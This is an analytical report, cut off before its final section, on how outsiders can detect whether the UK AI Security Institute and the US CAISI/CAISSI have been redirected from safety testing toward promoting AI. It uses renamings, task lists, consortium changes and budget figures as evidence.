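# Indicators for detecting mission conversion in government AI safety bodies

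## What mission conversion means and how it can be observed

Mission conversion occurs when an existing public body is redirected to new purposes but the organisation survives, often under the same name and law. Political scientists use the term for a kind of change that outsiders easily miss, because the body keeps its staff and budget but some years later does a different job from the one its founders gave it.

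Government AI safety bodies are young enough that their founding purposes are still fairly easy to look up. Britain and the United States both announced one around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. These bodies mainly do evaluation, which means testing AI models for dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone make a chemical weapon), weak safeguards or unwanted behaviour. Companies submit to this voluntarily, often before a model goes on sale. The British body (the UK institute) has since changed its name once and the American one (the US center) twice. Both belong to governments that also want their national AI industries to grow, which raises the worry about conversion, that a body founded to find faults in AI systems could end up doing promotion, meaning work intended to increase the adoption, sales or international standing of a country's AI industry.

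### Conversion and its neighbours

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen set out the idea of conversion in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a collection on institutional change in the advanced capitalist economies. They argued that large changes often happen in small steps that leave the formal structure in place, and they criticized the habit of treating institutions as stable until a shock breaks them. In conversion, people redirect an institution to new goals or functions. They can do so because rules never settle everything: designers fail to foresee later uses, compromises leave the wording vague, and the founding coalition breaks up while the institution remains.

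James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), sorted gradual change into four modes by asking what happens to the rules.

| Mode | Old rules disappear | Officials neglect old rules | Old rules have a new effect or use | New rules appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | yes | – | – | yes |
| Layering | no | no | no | yes |
| Drift | no | yes | yes | no |
| Conversion | no | no | yes | no |

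The last column matters most for detection. Anyone who reads the rulebook will notice displacement and layering because they add new text, but drift and conversion can happen without adding any.

Displacement replaces a body or its rules outright. In January 2025, President Trump replaced his predecessor's executive order on AI with a new one. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the new order revoked the old one and called on agencies to revise or rescind any actions they had taken under it that did not fit the new policy. The US center, which the earlier administration had created, still existed after the old order was revoked.

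Layering adds new tasks or units beside the old ones. When Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the British institute, he also gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, according to his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). The institute's work on weapons and cyber-attacks continued.

Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) describes drift in American social programmes, whose rules barely changed while the risks that families faced did, so the programmes covered less and less of those risks. AI testing can drift in the same way. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor on AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps without human prompting. Older tests checked only the final result, such as whether the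 agent had booked the right flight, and so missed serious mistakes along the way. A government tester who kept running those tests would cover a shrinking part of the danger, even though the official mission had not changed.

The clearest small example of conversion is the AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations attached to the US center. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the center, set up the consortium in 2024, and it grew to about 280 members. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name and changed the scope. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, this followed a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan for a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI". Existing members keep their places without reapplying. It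 is not a pure case of conversion, because members must sign an amendment, which counts as a new rule in Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, and the six new task groups include one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security.

Layering can also turn into conversion over time through what Streeck and Thelen call differential growth, in which the added part expands, the original part stagnates, and the balance shifts without anyone having decided that it should. In February 2026 the US center launched a programme to develop standards for AI agents. Its aim, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, is for agents to be "widely adopted with confidence". At launch, this was layering. If adoption projects later absorb most of the center's staff while evaluations dwindle, the launch will have been the first step of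 a conversion, which nobody could have known from the announcement alone.

### The two bodies and their names

| Date | Body | Event | Parent department |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | UK institute | Founding as the AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| November 2023 | US center | Announcement of the US AI Safety Institute | Department of Commerce, within NIST |
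| February 2025 | UK institute | Renaming to AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| 3 June 2025 | US center | Renaming to Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Department of Commerce, within NIST |
| Between 29 September and 12 October 2026 | US center | Renaming to Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Department of Commerce, within NIST |

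The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, traces the UK institute to a Foundation Model Taskforce that had operated since April 2023. The entry dates the renaming to January 2025, but Kyle's statement to Parliament, in which he writes that he is renaming the institute, is dated 24 February and is the better authority. For the first American renaming, ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), an advocacy group's notice dated 4 June, places Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement on 3 June.

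The second American renaming, to CAISSI, almost certainly happened between 29 September and 12 October 2026. Trump signed the order behind it, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. According to the passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the order requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" as far as the law permits. The name CAISSI had appeared in the news by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. October is the more likely month, but the renaming could have happened in the last days of September, since NIST had the new term on its general AI page by 30 September.

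### What survives when there is no founding law

Neither body rests on a founding statute of its own. NIST has one, dating from 1901, but the center is a unit that the Commerce Department created inside it. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within its department. The renamings show how little either legislature had to do with the matter: Lutnick announced his and Kyle informed Parliament of his, and neither man needed a vote. (A bill to put the US center into law, which a software trade association welcomed in SIIA's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), would alter this on the American side.)

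When a body is renamed, its office, staff, line in a departmental budget, and agreements under which companies hand over their models carry over. The agreements are perhaps the most telling, because the relationships with companies continued while the terms changed. In May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as building on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

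This is a problem for a definition based on the survival of a body's name and law. If the name had to survive, both cases would count as displacement, and announcing a new name would be enough to settle the question. A more useful rule is to treat a successor as the same body if it takes over its predecessor's staff, money and agreements without a break. By that rule, the 2026 center is the same body as the 2023 institute, even though Lutnick spoke in June 2025 of reforming it into something new.

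A statute also lets outsiders compare what an agency does with the duties listed in its founding act. For the AI safety bodies discussed here, web pages, press releases and ministerial statements set out the purpose, and officials can quickly rewrite those. An observer therefore has to assemble a baseline, which is a record of the body's purpose and work at a stated earlier date.

The missing law also changes how conversion appears. In the classic cases, people reinterpret old rules because changing them is too hard. A minister who can redraft the mission at will doesn't need to reinterpret it, so a conversion may come with an announcement. But because the wording is so easy to change, it may change without any change in what the body does. The text alone, whether changed or not, therefore can't establish whether the mission of one of these bodies has moved.

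A body's continuity depends on keeping enough of its people and functions. CNA relays a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. If enough people and functions followed them, only an empty office would remain in the Commerce Department, and any assessment of conversion would have to examine the work at the White House.

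### Three things that look like conversion

Starving a body of resources limits what it can do without changing its purpose. The US center gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That budget limits how much testing the center can do, but it does not show what the center is for. The pattern of a cut is more informative than its size. If every activity shrinks roughly in proportion, the body is being starved, but if evaluation shrinks while promotion grows, someone is redirecting it.

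Silencing is harder to distinguish from conversion, because it also removes the evidence. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had started asking why in August. A silenced body may run the same tests as before and pass the results to officials in private. In May the center said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, so a good deal of its work was out of public view even then. If a body kept reporting on foreign models but withheld its findings on domestic ones, that would be more suspicious than general silence, because it would give some indication of whom the body now served.

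A body may also openly reorder its priorities while keeping the same purpose. Kyle defended the British renaming on these grounds, saying that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit" and the priorities it had always had. The OECD entry instead describes a broader mandate. One practical way to judge whether the purpose has changed is to write the old one as an outcome, here something like fewer serious harms from advanced AI, and ask whether it still explains the new work. Work on the risks Kyle lists (weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse) clearly fits that outcome. The institute also still lists research on alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and on keeping control of systems that do not. By contrast, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation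 of American technologies by foreign governments" among the US center's tasks, which is difficult to derive from a purpose of finding dangers in models. However, this is one of six tasks, and the list does not show how much time staff spend on each.

### Kinds of signal and four tests for them

Outsiders can watch seven kinds of public signal.

- Mission wording takes in the name, the mission statement and the list of tasks.
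- Budgets show how much money the body has and sometimes how it divides it.
- Staffing covers who leads the body, who leaves and what skills it recruits.
- Publications reveal the mix of evaluation, guidance and promotion in its output.
- Silences are the things it used to publish and no longer does.
- Partners are the companies, agencies and foreign bodies it works with, and the terms matter as much as the names.
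- Reporting lines determine which officials direct the work and see the results first.

These differ a good deal in quality, and four tests help to grade them.

A good indicator measures change from a dated baseline. Live web pages are unreliable baselines because they can be edited in place. NIST's general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still has its creation date of 2 June 2017, but NIST has since edited it, and its heading follows the order of September 2026. Only archived copies and dated documents, such as ministerial statements, preserve what came before. The choice of date also affects the answer. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* compared the center of June 2025 with its predecessor and found the primary role "more or less the same". Starting from June 2025 misses any earlier changes, and starting from 2023 counts the changes of two administrations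 together.

The test of specificity asks whether a signal would have appeared anyway. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number: how many times more probable the signal is if the mission has been converted than if it has not. It enters the calculation like this:

odds of conversion after the signal = odds before × P(signal | converted) / P(signal | not converted)

Suppose an observer starts with a 30% probability that a body has converted (all figures here are invented). A signal that appears in 90% of converted bodies and 80% of unconverted ones has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and raises the estimate to roughly 33%. A signal that appears in 40% of converted bodies but only 5% of unconverted ones has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises it to about 77%, even though most converted bodies never show it.

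The center's second renaming is nearly uninformative. The same order led the Pentagon to rename its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the department expected existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships to continue. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the State Department went further, extending the new term to official titles while preserving legal language and historical records. When every agency must adopt a phrase, its appearance in one agency's name can easily be mistaken for a sign of mission conversion. Only the parts of the new name that the order did not dictate could be evidence about the center in particular.

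It matters how hard an indicator is to fake, because officials know that people are watching and may have reasons to mislead in either direction. A converted body may keep its old safety language to reassure critics. An unconverted one may adopt the language of innovation to please a new government while testing models as before, which is one reading of FedScoop's finding in June 2025. Language is easy to fake in both cases. A count of completed evaluations is a little harder to fake, since company partners would know if it were false. A detailed report that outside researchers can check is harder still, and so is a large team of specialists whom the body has to pay every month.

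The last test is speed, or how soon the signal appears after the mission changes. Wording can change overnight, budgets mostly follow an annual cycle, and staff leave over months. A halt in publication takes especially long to recognize because at first it looks the same as a delay. Sixteen days after the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing, the center released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft gives guidance on measuring how much an AI system adds to what a person can do. It doesn't report how a particular model performed, so it is only a partial exception to the reported halt.

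## What the name and mission statement say

The US center is on its third name in three years, after changes in June 2025 and autumn 2026. Its listed tasks changed less than the new names would suggest, and the sharpest shift in wording came in March 2026, when the name stayed the same.

### The US center at four dates

In May 2024 the center, still under its first name, released a strategic vision. According to NIST's announcement, the center planned to advance the science of AI safety and to facilitate "safe and responsible AI innovation". The vision was based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The announcement also included plans to convene similar institutes from other countries in the San Francisco area later that year.

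"Innovation" was part of the mission before the Trump administration put it in the name. The idea that innovation depends on safety disappeared in 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the new name that June, uses the word "safety" only in the old name. It uses "security" instead, although Lutnick also complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

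The statement makes the center "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, and lists six tasks. Five deal with guidelines, agreements with companies, and evaluations. The sixth is to represent US interests abroad by guarding against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. The 2024 and 2025 texts differ most on this task, because the earlier plan for dealing with foreign governments was to convene their safety institutes.

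The name was still unsettled a few days before the announcement. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that kept the word "safety". One of its sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Two days earlier, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick had said at an awards ceremony that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" Officials therefore dropped "safety" from the name late, apparently without rethinking the job. An observer who relied on names would have reached the opposite conclusion about much the same body if officials had kept the earlier name.

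On 27 March, NIST (2026) presented five "focus areas" for the center to its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The table lists them alongside the six tasks from June 2025 and the six on the current CAISI page, and shows each item's position in its list.

| Task | June 2025 | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines and standards for the security of AI systems | 1st | 4th, as "secure deployment" of US AI | 1st |
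| Agreements with companies; evaluation of capabilities that may threaten national security | 2nd | absent | 2nd |
| Assessment of US and rival systems, foreign adoption and international competition | 3rd | 3rd, as tracking competition with China | 3rd |
| Search for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | 4th | absent | 4th |
| Joint evaluation work with other agencies | 5th | absent | 5th |
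| Resistance to foreign regulation; US dominance of standards | 6th | 2nd, as shaping the international environment for US AI | 6th |
| Diffusion and adoption of AI in the US economy | absent | 1st | absent |
| Protection of US AI from adversaries | absent | 5th | absent |

The word "adoption" shows the change best. It appears once in the June 2025 tasks, which include assessing the adoption of foreign AI systems. In March 2026, the center is to support the adoption of AI at home and of American AI abroad. The June 2025 wording also says AI capabilities might pose risks to national security, whereas the March 2026 wording treats American AI as something to protect. Of all the wording about the US center, this change most strongly suggests a turn towards promotion.

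A fairly innocent explanation, though, is that the center may have described itself in the administration's terms so that it could carry on testing models. A later slide in the same presentation gives the center the goal of leading evaluations of frontier models, American and foreign, and lists tests for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Most of the slides also tie NIST's activities to items in the administration's AI Action Plan, and the presentation ends with a question to the committee about how NIST should engage people on "AI development and adoption".

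One slide is stronger evidence of conversion. It describes roundtables on what stops healthcare, finance and education from adopting AI, which are meant to produce a roadmap of evaluation projects by the center that would lower those barriers. The center would still be evaluating AI in these projects, but to get more people to use it.

By autumn, the center's public mission page still included none of this language. NIST lists the same six tasks there, in the same order, as in June 2025. The March focus areas may have been a temporary way of presenting the center's work, or the center may have priorities that the page omits.

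### Comparing two texts line by line

These comparisons are easy to do badly, mostly because a reader who expects a change will find one. A fixed procedure helps.

1. Get a dated copy of each text. For a web page, use a capture from a public archive such as the Wayback Machine and write down the capture date. The code of NIST's pages also contains a "modified" date, but that shows only that someone edited the page, and not what they edited.
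2. Pair texts of the same kind where possible. A strategic vision, a slide and an "About" page differ in length and purpose even when the body behind them hasn't changed.
3. Reverse any substitution that a higher authority imposed on every agency.
4. Match the tasks one by one, and mark each as kept, reworded, moved, dropped or added.
5. For each task, write down the verb, its object and what the work is for.

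The June 2025 statement and the current CAISSI page both contain a full task list, so they can be compared directly. They list the same six tasks in the same order, but the wording of five differs, mostly because "SI" replaces "AI" eight times. Apart from those replacements and the center's own name, four tasks are identical. The other two now refer to "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI programme. That could reflect a change in how the center and the laboratory work together, or it could just be an editorial change.

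Only the fifth task is unchanged, and it still refers to the Department of Defense, which the March slides had already abbreviated as "DoW", for Department of War. Whoever updated the page in the autumn probably replaced only the required terms. If so, the page reflects what officials decided in June 2025 and is poor evidence of what they want now.

Comparing the June statement with the current page also produces a false alarm. The statement promises that the center will continue to operate within NIST, and the page has no such sentence. Although the omission looks ominous given the reported plan to move senior officials to the White House, a page on NIST's own website hardly needs to mention that the center belongs to NIST, and such reassurances are normal in press releases and rare on "About" pages.

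A simple rule for the last step is to count one verb-object pair for each thing the center says it will do, leaving out verbs that only introduce a partner ("work with") or explain another verb. Under this rule, the six tasks contain ten pairs and the five focus areas contain five.

| Kind of object | June 2025 and autumn 2026 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations and evaluation methods | 5 (lead three times, develop, conduct) | 0 |
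| Guidelines, standards and agreements | 3 (develop, assist, establish) | 0 |
| Competition with China | 0 | 1 (track) |
| Security of American AI | 0 | 2 (support, protect) |
| Adoption and American standing abroad | 2 (represent, ensure) | 2 (support, shape) |

Evaluation falls from half of the pairs to none, and promotion rises from a fifth to two-fifths. The exact numbers are unreliable because slide headings are vaguer than task lists, and some pairs could go in another row (the evaluations in the third task include the state of international competition). Counting also gives a large testing programme the same weight as a seat at a standards meeting. Having two people sort the pairs separately is still useful, because where they disagree, the wording is too loose to support a conclusion.

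### Why "Super Intelligence" says little about the center

The eight substitutions come from the September 2026 order. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the text. The order covers correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents across the executive branch, and exempts earlier regulations, contracts, grants and other historical documents. It defines "Super Intelligence" using the existing federal statute's definition of "artificial intelligence", so an agency that follows the order still works on the same technology.

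Trump's reasons were also unrelated to testing models. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, he had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

Every agency has to use the phrase, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. Even the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, now has a page headed "Super Intelligence". The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition of the phrase. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most powerful systems, an agency's use of the phrase would become some evidence of what it works on.

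In the meantime, the order can badly mislead anyone who doesn't know about it. NIST now invites organisations to join its consortium and help "promote the development of super intelligence (SI)". People in the AI field generally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human abilities, so a reader could conclude that NIST has decided to help build one. As recently as July, NIST stated the same aim using the word "AI".

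The change in terminology also affects searches. A count of the phrase "AI safety" on federal websites should fall after September 2026 regardless of what the agencies are doing. The old term also remains in some places. A recent NIST listing includes both the center's guidance on incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation" and a notice about using "Artificial Intelligence" for cybersecurity, so searches covering the autumn of 2026 need both terms.

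The order left the center some choice over its name. A plain substitution would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation, but officials added "Advancing" and moved "Innovation" ahead of "Standards". These changes could signal a priority, but they also produced an acronym close to the old one, which may have been the only aim.

### The British institute and the claim that its work "won't change"

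Peter Kyle announced the renaming of the British institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and said that its work "won't change". Ten days later he gave his reasons in a written statement to Parliament and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee.

The statement and the letter differ in tense. In the statement, as UK Parliament records it, Kyle says the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias. In the letter, Kyle (2025) writes that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The present tense describes the existing situation, while the future tense reads more naturally as a decision. Whether the letter marks the end of a task or confirms an existing limit depends on whether the institute had been working on bias.

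A fair test of what the institute had "always" done requires a text from before it was renamed. In November 2024, the institute joined nine counterparts in a mission statement by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which describes them as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". Whether that aim covers research on biased systems depends on how broadly one defines "safety". Kyle kept work on bias in his department but assigned it to other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

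In the letter, Kyle describes two changes to the institute's work. He had set up the criminal misuse team, and he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". His claim therefore holds up better if he meant the core of the mission, since the letter keeps the institute working on chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. He also warned Onwurah that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, which suggests he did not want to confine the institute to crime and defence.

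By June 2026 the AI Security Institute described its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and listed seven of its research areas.

| Subject | Kyle's letter and statement, February 2025 | Institute's page, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber-attacks | included | an example |
| Chemical and biological weapons | included | absent from the examples |
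| Fraud and child sexual abuse | included, with a new team for crime | absent from the examples |
| Risks from the models themselves | included, as a risk of the future | three examples: alignment, control, autonomy |
| Safeguards against misuse | absent | an example |
| Influence on people's views | absent | an example |
| Resilience of society | absent | an example |
| Bias and freedom of speech | excluded | absent from the examples |

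The list gives only examples, so the absence of chemical and biological weapons, which come first among the dangers in Kyle's letter, is no reason to think the institute has stopped working on those risks. The same applies to fraud and child abuse. The additions are more informative because someone chose to include them. Risks from the models themselves took up one paragraph at the end of the letter and now account for three of the seven examples. The list also includes research on how AI might influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, which goes beyond a narrow idea of security.

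The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name but still uses the word to describe its work, which includes helping companies improve their "safety and security". The US center lost the word from its name and its task list at the same time. Judged by wording alone, the British institute has changed much less.

### The consortium and the international network

NIST's consortium changed its stated purpose more than its tasks. NIST dropped "Safety" from the group's name in May 2026 and announced that it would focus on "AI innovation and adoption". The American National Standards Institute's summary, *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), also lists promoting US-developed AI technology among the group's aims. According to FedScoop, NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, presented the change as a way to encourage "extraordinary AI technological innovations".

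The task groups are much more sober than the name and mission statement. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, much of the earlier work will continue, and all six groups work on testing, measuring or documenting AI systems or finding their weaknesses. NIST is restarting the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another group, which will work with the intelligence community's research agency, has "Bias" in its title and covers misinformation, even though the AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk management framework.

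An observer could infer from the announcement alone that the consortium had converted to promotion, but its list of groups looks like that of a safety consortium with a new name. Either reading could be right, because a new purpose may take a year or more to change the consortium's tasks. NIST did not expect activities to resume in earnest until August 2026.

Members' descriptions of the consortium won't help to decide whether its mission has changed, because their amended agreements restrict what they may publicly say about it to a fixed text. That text gives the aim as promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI", and more members repeating it adds no further evidence.

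The international network's name doesn't specify its purpose. The network began in November 2024 to start what its members called "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". In early December 2025, the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The release uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name, and it presents public trust as vital to adoption.

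Measurement can serve different ends, so the new name would fit a network that tests models to find dangers or one that tests them to reassure buyers. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul at which members continued to outline best practice for evaluations, and it links evaluation to both trust and adoption. Ten members share the name, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. At most, the change shows that a name with "safety" in it no longer suited the group as a whole, after its American and British members had already dropped the word from their own names.

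### How much weight wording can bear

Changes in wording are easy to check against a baseline, because the Commerce statement and Kyle's letter have fixed dates and text. They can also be an early indicator, because the wording can change before the work does.

This indicator has poor specificity. The AI Action Plan is a plausible source for both the March focus areas and the consortium's new purpose, and it applied to NIST as a whole, so the two shouldn't count as independent signs that the center has converted. Informed readers also disagree about the same words. ARI called the June 2025 announcement "the continuation of the Institute's core mission", while FedScoop, looking back a year later, described a pivot away from safety.

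A rough calculation shows how much the March slide, the most suggestive of these texts, should change the estimated probability of conversion. If half of all converted centers would put adoption first in such a presentation, and a fifth of unconverted ones would do so to please the administration (both figures are guesses), the likelihood ratio is 2.5. That raises a starting estimate of 30% to about 52%, which is a good reason to look further but leaves conversion about as likely as not. If two-fifths of unconverted centers would do the same, the estimate rises only to about 35%.

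Wording is also easy to fake, and it can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. A new name can cause false alarm when the work hasn't changed, and a real change can go unnoticed because officials haven't updated the mission page.

Some statements, however, are more binding than others. Kyle's letter went to the chair of a committee that can question him about it, and it commits him to a named team and a stated exclusion, both of which outsiders can check. A phrase such as "pro-innovation" commits nobody to anything. The most useful statements imply changes that would be visible elsewhere, such as in staffing or budgets. If supporting adoption really is the US center's first priority, people and money should eventually move to it from evaluation, and an observer can record that prediction before the next budget appears.

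## Where the money goes

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, released in April 2026, requests $27 million for the US center, about $16 million more than before. Most of the increase would go to testing AI models. This suggests that adoption had not become the center's first priority by March, since NIST should then have soon asked Congress to fund it.

This is some evidence against conversion, but Congress may refuse a request, and NIST gave no breakdown of the center's existing spending. Both problems will recur for anyone who uses budgets to detect a change of mission.

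### From request to spending

The US government's fiscal year starts on 1 October and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ended in September 2026. Several documents contain information about the center's money, some more than others.

| Document | Author | What it shows about the center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget request | NIST, with White House approval | The amount sought and the reasons for any change |
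| Committee reports | House and Senate appropriations committees | What each chamber wants to give it |
| Appropriations act | Congress | Only the total for the NIST account that funds it |
| Explanatory statement | Appropriations committees | One amount, with a short description |
| Spend plan | NIST | How NIST means to divide the money, though the plan goes to the committees and may stay there |
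| Request two years later | NIST | Actual spending on AI across NIST |

For most purposes, the explanatory statement is the most useful document. It isn't part of the act, but section 4 of the 2026 act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives it the effect of a formal agreement between the two chambers on how to allocate the funds. It helps to check which version you have, because House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6938* (2026), a page of links to the bill's documents, has both the original statement for the Commerce Department and a revision from 7 January. Trump signed the act on 23 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

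The spend plan would be more useful, since agencies have to send it to the appropriators within 45 days of enactment. NIST's deadline was 9 March. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST's budget and policy chiefs, still listed the plan as under review in the executive branch on 27 March.

Figures for actual spending come out late and can mislead. Congress gave NIST $51.0 million for AI in 2025 and $56.0 million in 2026, a rise of about 10%. Obligations, the sums NIST legally commits to pay, rose 83% over the same period, from $38.2 million to an expected $70.0 million. They rose faster mostly because NIST carried over money it hadn't committed in 2025. A chart that switched between the two measures partway through would show a sharp rise or fall in funding that didn't happen.

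The layout of the budget has also changed. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on the 2027 requests, NIST divided its research account among seven new programs in place of the previous three headings. Older requests therefore have no line that matches the new AI line. The safest comparison uses the 2025 and 2026 columns in the 2027 request, where NIST has recalculated those years itself.

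### The American figures

| Fiscal year | Amount for the center | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $10 million | Received |
| 2025 | $10 million | Received |
| 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Appropriation and loan |
| 2027 | $27 million | Administration's request |
| 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Proposed in H.R. 9363 |
| No set year | About $100 million a year | Estimate by the bill's sponsor |

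Except for the loan, the first three rows come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' computer systems, and is spreading it over two years. That gives the center about $15 million this year. The extra money is temporary, so a fall back to $10 million when it runs out would not be evidence of a change in the center's purpose.

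NIST's accounts include a 2025 transfer of $4.3 million for "IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, which manages the fund. This may be part of the loan, but that is only a guess, because NIST doesn't name the unit that received the money and the sum is less than half the loan.

H.R. 9363, the bill to put the center into law, would authorize up to $20 million a year, but appropriators would still have to provide the money each year. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he said that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources instead cited a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling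 set by the appropriations committee, then $20 million. If they are right, the $20 million figure is weak evidence of how much testing the committee thinks the country needs.

The $27 million request also calls for some caution, because NIST has asked for large increases before without receiving the full amount. For 2025, it sought $47.7 million more for AI research, testing and standards, and $975 million for the whole research account (NIST, 2024). The account received $857.2 million, and the center stayed at $10 million.

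### Money that belongs to NIST

A figure of $55 million also circulates. Cummings (2026) calls it the center's largest allocation in history in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article on the website of a company that sells help with grant applications. But later in the article, she splits it into $10 million for the center and $45 million for research elsewhere in NIST.

In the explanatory statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the committees direct "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding NIST's AI efforts through the center. The $55 million is therefore a minimum for all of NIST's AI work, and the $10 million is a maximum for the center. ARI (2026) and the other groups that signed its letter to the appropriators read the passage the same way. NIST's figure of $56.0 million for AI in 2026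 is also consistent with this reading.

The exact amount is slightly uncertain, because the words "up to" allowed NIST to give the center less than $10 million. The 2027 request, however, puts the center's existing base at $11 million. NIST's inflation adjustment of about 1.7% would add less than $0.2 million to $10 million. The rest of the difference may be rounding or money from another source.

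Counting NIST's spending on AI adoption as the center's would be a more serious mistake. In December 2025 NIST awarded $20 million to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, to set up two AI centers, one to raise productivity in manufacturing and one to protect critical infrastructure from cyberthreats. Both are to develop AI agents and get companies to use them. NIST also planned to invest up to $70 million over five years in an institute for AI in manufacturing, with at least as much to come from nonfederal sources.

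The announcement mentions the US center as another part of NIST's AI work, and Cummings describes the two MITRE centers as part of NIST's "AI safety infrastructure" in an article mostly about the US center. A reader could easily add all of this money together. Suppose the US center spends $7 million of its $10 million on evaluation. Adding the MITRE award would raise the total to $30 million and lower the evaluation share from 70% to 23%, although nothing at the center had changed. The manufacturing institute's money comes from a separate program, Manufacturing USA, which has its own account of $37 million a year.

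A workable rule is to count only money that a budget document assigns to the center by name or that the center's own staff control. The MITRE award meets neither condition. It is still evidence about NIST, whose leaders evidently wanted to fund adoption and found another organisation to do it. That arguably reduces the need to convert the US center for that purpose. The label "adoption" is a bit too simple, since the new centers will also evaluate technology and work to reduce the risks of insecure AI.

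NIST said it would use "existing resources" for the new centers but not which programs would lose money. If some of that money came from AI research elsewhere in NIST that supports the US center's tests, the US center could lose that help while its own $10 million stayed the same.

### The British budget

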